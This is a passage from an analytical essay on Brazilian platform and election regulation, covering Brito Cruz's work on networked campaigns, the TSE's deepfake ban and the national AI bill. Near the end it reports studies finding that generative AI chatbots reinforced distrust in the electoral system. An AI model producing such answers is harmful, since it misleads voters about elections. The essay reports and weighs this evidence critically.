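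He had also thought that the decrees might come up in the review. The final text doesn't name them, but it recognises the president's power to regulate the subject and organise its supervision. This makes it harder to argue that only Congress could give the ANPD its role, though it doesn't protect every provision of the decrees from challenge. The association ABLE has since gone to court to suspend the decrees. According to *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação* (Machado da Costa, 2026), ABLE argues that the government issued the rules without an impact analysis and that they could drive out small platforms.

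His expectations about Congress are harder to assess. He thought that the ruling and the decrees would reduce the court's pressure on legislators, because a new regime already existed, and that platforms might now lobby for a law to replace it. The court repeated its appeal to Congress but set no deadline. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in Stanford's database of liability law, still predicts that Congress will rewrite Article 19. ABLE's lawsuit shows that opponents are using the courts, but it is not evidence for or against lobbying.

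His warning about a later president remains untested. On 26 October 2026, Brasil de Fato's *Regulação das big techs precisa estar na agenda prioritária de Lula 4* (2026) was already discussing priorities for a fourth Lula term, so a hostile successor is not an immediate threat. If a later president did revoke the decrees, the court's liability rules would survive, and the main loss would be the ANPD's supervision. The agency may face a more immediate risk from inside the government. In September, technology companies feared that a Justice Ministry initiative would hollow out its role, as Machado da Costa reported in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (2026).

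## Election campaigns, deepfakes and the AI bill

The Supreme Court left election content to electoral law and the TSE, a field Brito Cruz had studied for years. His book *Novo jogo, velhas regras* ("New game, old rules", 2020) is about democracy and law in an age of new political advertising and fake news. Brito Cruz and colleagues cite it in their January 2025 brief when discussing the problems that influencers and paid promotion pose for laws written before the digital age, such as electoral law. He set out his reasoning on the subject at length in his doctoral thesis, *Definindo as regras do jogo* (2019).

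### From orchestras to networks

Brito Cruz compares the television campaign to an orchestra conducted by politicians and their marketing specialists. The internet allowed people whom no campaign had hired to take part. A free Facebook post that takes a few minutes to write can reach more people than a television spot costing millions of reais. A campaign therefore becomes a network of official staff, contractors, influencers, partisan websites and volunteers. The candidate controls some of them and is allied with others. The rest work in what Brito Cruz calls synergy, helping the campaign because they want the same candidate to win.

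He argues that platforms still stand between politicians and the people, and that their business decisions affect which messages spread. He rejects Jair Bolsonaro's claim, made at the ceremony that certified his 2018 victory, that politicians were now in direct contact with the people.

Bolsonaro's campaign is his main Brazilian example, because it had little access to television time or public party funds and relied on a network instead. But he calls the evidence on 2018 preliminary. The thesis contains no large data set of its own, and he avoids claiming that particular messages changed votes. It is therefore a good guide to how the campaign was organised, but not to why Bolsonaro won. More than one side used the new methods. In *‘Leaflets’, memes, and chain messages*, Brito Cruz, Massaro and Borges (2019) studied the election spam that people received on WhatsApp and found that it included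 candidates from outside Bolsonaro's camp.

### What the old rules take for granted

Brazilian electoral law is built around the concept of *propaganda eleitoral*, or election advertising. This was easy to recognise on television, but Brito Cruz writes that online it can be defined very broadly or very narrowly. Judges who want to keep candidates on an equal footing can treat almost any post about a candidate as advertising, while those who want to protect free expression can limit the term to what politicians publish on their official profiles.

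The law also assumes that a campaign has a central organiser who can answer for it, and that it starts and ends on fixed dates. The usual remedy is to remove the offending material and punish whoever produced it. Candidates filed record numbers of removal requests as the internet grew, and the conflict led to threats to block platforms and the arrest of their executives. Brito Cruz calls this a vicious cycle of content control. Court orders can't restore the control that television allowed, so candidates ask for more orders. They also sue for publicity, since a favourable ruling becomes news during the campaign.

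A 2017 reform eased the conflict by letting campaigns pay to boost posts and limiting platforms' liability. Brito Cruz considered the new balance fragile.

Congress had passed rules against manipulation as well as content. Since 2009, it has been illegal to falsely attribute online election advertising to someone else. In 2013 Congress made it a crime, punishable by two to four years' detention, to hire groups of people to insult candidates online, and in 2017 it banned election posts from accounts with false identities. But Brito Cruz searched news reports, official press releases and court decisions and found no sign that the authorities had broken up a large operation between 2009 and 2014.

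He found only one court case involving a bot. In 2018 Geraldo Alckmin's presidential campaign used an openly automated bot to message people who commented "Bolsonaro" on Alckmin's Facebook page. Bolsonaro's party won its complaint, but only because the bot directed people to a website that broke the formal rules for election advertising.

He blames this partly on weak institutions and partly on the difficulty of detecting bots reliably. Privacy was no better protected. In 2013 the TSE agreed to give voters' data to Serasa Experian, a credit bureau, in exchange for digital certificates, but backed out after criticism in the press. In 2018 would-be presidential candidates used Serasa's databases to target Facebook advertisements. Congress passed a general data protection law that August, too late to affect the election.

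### Three paths to reform

At the end of the thesis, Brito Cruz suggests three changes:

- **Abandon the concept of election advertising online.** It would survive for television and other settings where it is obvious. On the internet, electoral judges would apply a short set of rules against abusive behaviour, such as running fake accounts, whatever the message and whoever was behind it. They would also have to publish detailed reports on removal requests.
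- **Watch money and data more closely.** Campaigns would disclose more about their online spending, and the law would ban some kinds of spending and some kinds of coordination. Electoral authorities would also enforce data protection.
- **Make campaigns answer for their supporters.** He borrows from football, where clubs can face penalties for what organised fans do, and from corporate compliance, where a company has to show that it took precautions.

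The first and third proposals are hard to combine. The first lets a judge act against a network of fake accounts without asking whether it has any link to a candidate, but the third requires the judge to decide which candidate's supporters are involved. Brito Cruz himself recognizes the main danger, which is that a badly designed rule would let people sabotage a rival's campaign.

In *Internet e eleições no Brasil*, a more practical report for InternetLab, Brito Cruz, Massaro and colleagues (2019) recommended that campaigns declare which databases they use and that voters have a channel for reporting election spam. The law permitted boosting posts only to promote or benefit a candidate or party, and they wanted it to allow paid posts that criticise candidates too. They argued that the executive should not implement campaign rules, since its leaders have a direct interest in the next election.

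The same report warned Congress against changing the Marco Civil's liability rules in ways that would encourage platforms to remove disputed posts without a court order. The Supreme Court made such a change in 2025, yet Brito Cruz and his co-authors welcomed the ruling. He has consistently favored regulating systems and conduct, but he seems to have become more willing to accept changes to Article 19.

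### What he told Congress in November 2019

Brito Cruz presented this diagnosis to the congressional inquiry on fake news. In *Redes de comunicação política em tempos de transformação* (2019), the slides for his testimony, he described an electoral system that relied solely on removing content and punishing those responsible. He argued that it overprotected politicians' honour and did too little for vulnerable groups.

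He told the inquiry that content control could not be the only remedy. He said legislators should keep it to a minimum and combine it with "agnostic" protection of access to information, meaning protection that does not depend on a message's content. A rule against fake accounts, for example, applies equally to praise and insults. He also recommended data protection, good practice for influencers and more transparency from platforms.

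In the thesis he accepts that some discriminatory speech drives people out of public debate, and that protecting them brings content removal back into the discussion. But he worried about who would decide what to remove. Germany's 2017 law threatened platforms with heavy fines if they left clearly illegal posts up, in some cases for more than 24 hours. He thought copying it would be risky in Brazil, where courts are inconsistent about what is illegal.

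He also raised three longer-term questions for Congress: when a campaign begins online, what counts as election advertising, and who is responsible in a networked campaign.

### A supporter's messages before the campaign

A simple case raises all three questions. A factory owner in Campinas wants a friend to become mayor. In June, about two months before official campaigning starts, he buys a list of 50,000 phone numbers and pays a firm to send them WhatsApp messages praising her. The firm also runs 200 fake Facebook profiles that automatically post compliments about her, and she doesn't know about any of this.

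The rules that Brito Cruz was criticising in 2019 fitted this case badly:

1. The law banned paid election advertising online, except for boosted posts, but allowed campaigning by electronic message. Brito Cruz and colleagues wanted precise rules on which messages were legal.
2. The fake profiles could lead to a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 reais. The 2013 crime would not apply, because it covers paid insults and these posts are compliments.
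3. The friend would probably escape responsibility, since she neither controlled nor coordinated the scheme.
4. Her campaign accounts would not show the money, which someone else had spent before the campaign began.
5. Private messages are invisible to the electoral authorities unless someone who receives them makes a report.

Under his proposals, the fake profiles would be unlawful whatever they posted and whoever ran them. Data protection rules would cover the phone list, because the people on it had not agreed to this use of their numbers. The friend might have to show that she had taken reasonable care, for example by telling supporters not to buy lists and by disowning the scheme once she heard of it. A volunteer who only praised her to friends would face no penalty.

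But a rival could pay for the same messages to get her into trouble, so the standard of care would have to be realistic. The date also remains a problem. A rule about campaign spending needs a starting date, whereas a rule about behaviour, such as using fake profiles, can apply all year. The 2019 report recommends a debate on the pre-campaign period but doesn't propose a date.

### The TSE's rules of 2024

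The TSE issued Resolution 23.732 before the 2024 municipal elections. It bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has consented. Campaigns may use other AI-generated material if they label it. The Campinas candidate could use a labelled AI-generated background in a video. She could not use a deepfake of a dead former mayor endorsing her, even if his family agreed. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or the office they have won.

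The resolution also requires platforms to maintain libraries of political advertisements and adapt their moderation systems. Brito Cruz and colleagues connect the advertising rules to the 2022 election, when people used paid promotion to spread disinformation about electronic voting.

In 2019, Brito Cruz and his InternetLab co-authors asked platforms to show the public who paid for political advertising, how much they paid, and which audiences it targeted. The advertisement libraries are close to what they requested. The deepfake ban also partly fits his focus on behaviour, because a judge need not decide whether the message is true. But the judge still has to decide whether a video helps or harms a candidate, which is easy for a campaign advertisement and harder for a joke by someone unconnected to the campaign.

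Participants in the November 2024 workshop discussed how difficult the new duties were to put into practice. They praised the courts' work but thought the courts were at the limits of their legal powers and of their capacity to supervise campaigns and platforms at once. The TSE has the unusual advantage of being able to act without waiting for a complaint.

### Why deepfakes were rarer than expected

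In the January 2025 brief, Brito Cruz and colleagues remark that deepfakes were less common in the 2024 elections than people had anticipated. They suggest that the TSE's ban may be part of the reason. They cite two surveys for the finding that deepfakes were rarer:

- *IA no primeiro turno* (2024), by the research group Aláfia Lab and the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, took stock of AI use up to the first round of voting.
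- *Construindo consensos* (2024), from IDP, examined decisions on deepfakes by the regional electoral courts.

Neither kind of evidence can show that the ban was the reason deepfakes were "rarer than expected". Court decisions cover only the deepfakes that somebody found and took to court, so a video that circulated in private WhatsApp groups may never appear. A survey of the first round doesn't cover the runoffs. Above all, the ban applied nationwide, so there was no comparable group of Brazilian cities without it. The expectation was also only a forecast, which may have been too high.

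Other explanations are plausible. Campaigns may have found that ordinary editing and influencers served them just as well. In *Por que impacto da IA em eleições pode estar sendo exagerado*, Braun (2026) reports Oxford researcher Felix Simon's view that AI has far less power to sway elections than people had imagined. Simon argues that the internet is already full of disinformation and that producing more of it does not mean a greater effect. If he is right, candidates had little to gain from deepfakes even without a ban. The ban may still have worked, since the risk of losing office is a strong deterrent, but the evidence shows only that this is possible.

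### Chatbots in the 2026 election

InternetLab also tested how generative AI tools responded to requests about the 2026 general election. According to Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, the institute found that the tools had been reinforcing distrust in the electoral system. Brito Cruz does not appear to have commented on the finding.

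An FGV study examined how AI systems presented candidates. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports that the systems avoided recommending anyone, but named President Lula first in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both him and Flávio Bolsonaro. Caparroz cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. An incumbent president may come first because more has been written about him.

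Both studies examine chatbots' answers, so researchers would also need to know how many voters asked such questions and whether the answers changed their minds to estimate an effect on the election. Simon's scepticism is relevant here too, although his point that the internet is already full of disinformation applies less well to a chatbot answering a voter's own question.

Chatbots also fit the old legal categories even less well than networked campaigns did. When a chatbot's answer casts doubt on the voting machines, there may be no candidate, supporter or advertiser behind it. Removing that answer achieves little, because the chatbot will generate a new one for the next voter who asks. A regulator would have to look at how the company tests and corrects its system, which is closer to the duty of care than to traditional electoral law.

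### The AI bill

The Senate passed PL 2338/2023, Brazil's proposed general law on AI, in December 2024. The Senate's text would ban systems it considers excessively risky, such as those that governments might use to score citizens on their social behaviour. It would permit high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and education, but would require their developers and users to assess their impact and provide for human oversight. People affected by such a system's decision could ask for an explanation and human review. The ANPD would coordinate supervision with sector regulators.

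The bill then went to a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies. Submissions from civil society included Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). CGI.br, the Internet Steering Committee, also sent comments at this stage and described the bill as the country's main legislative proposal on AI. Brito Cruz does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill.
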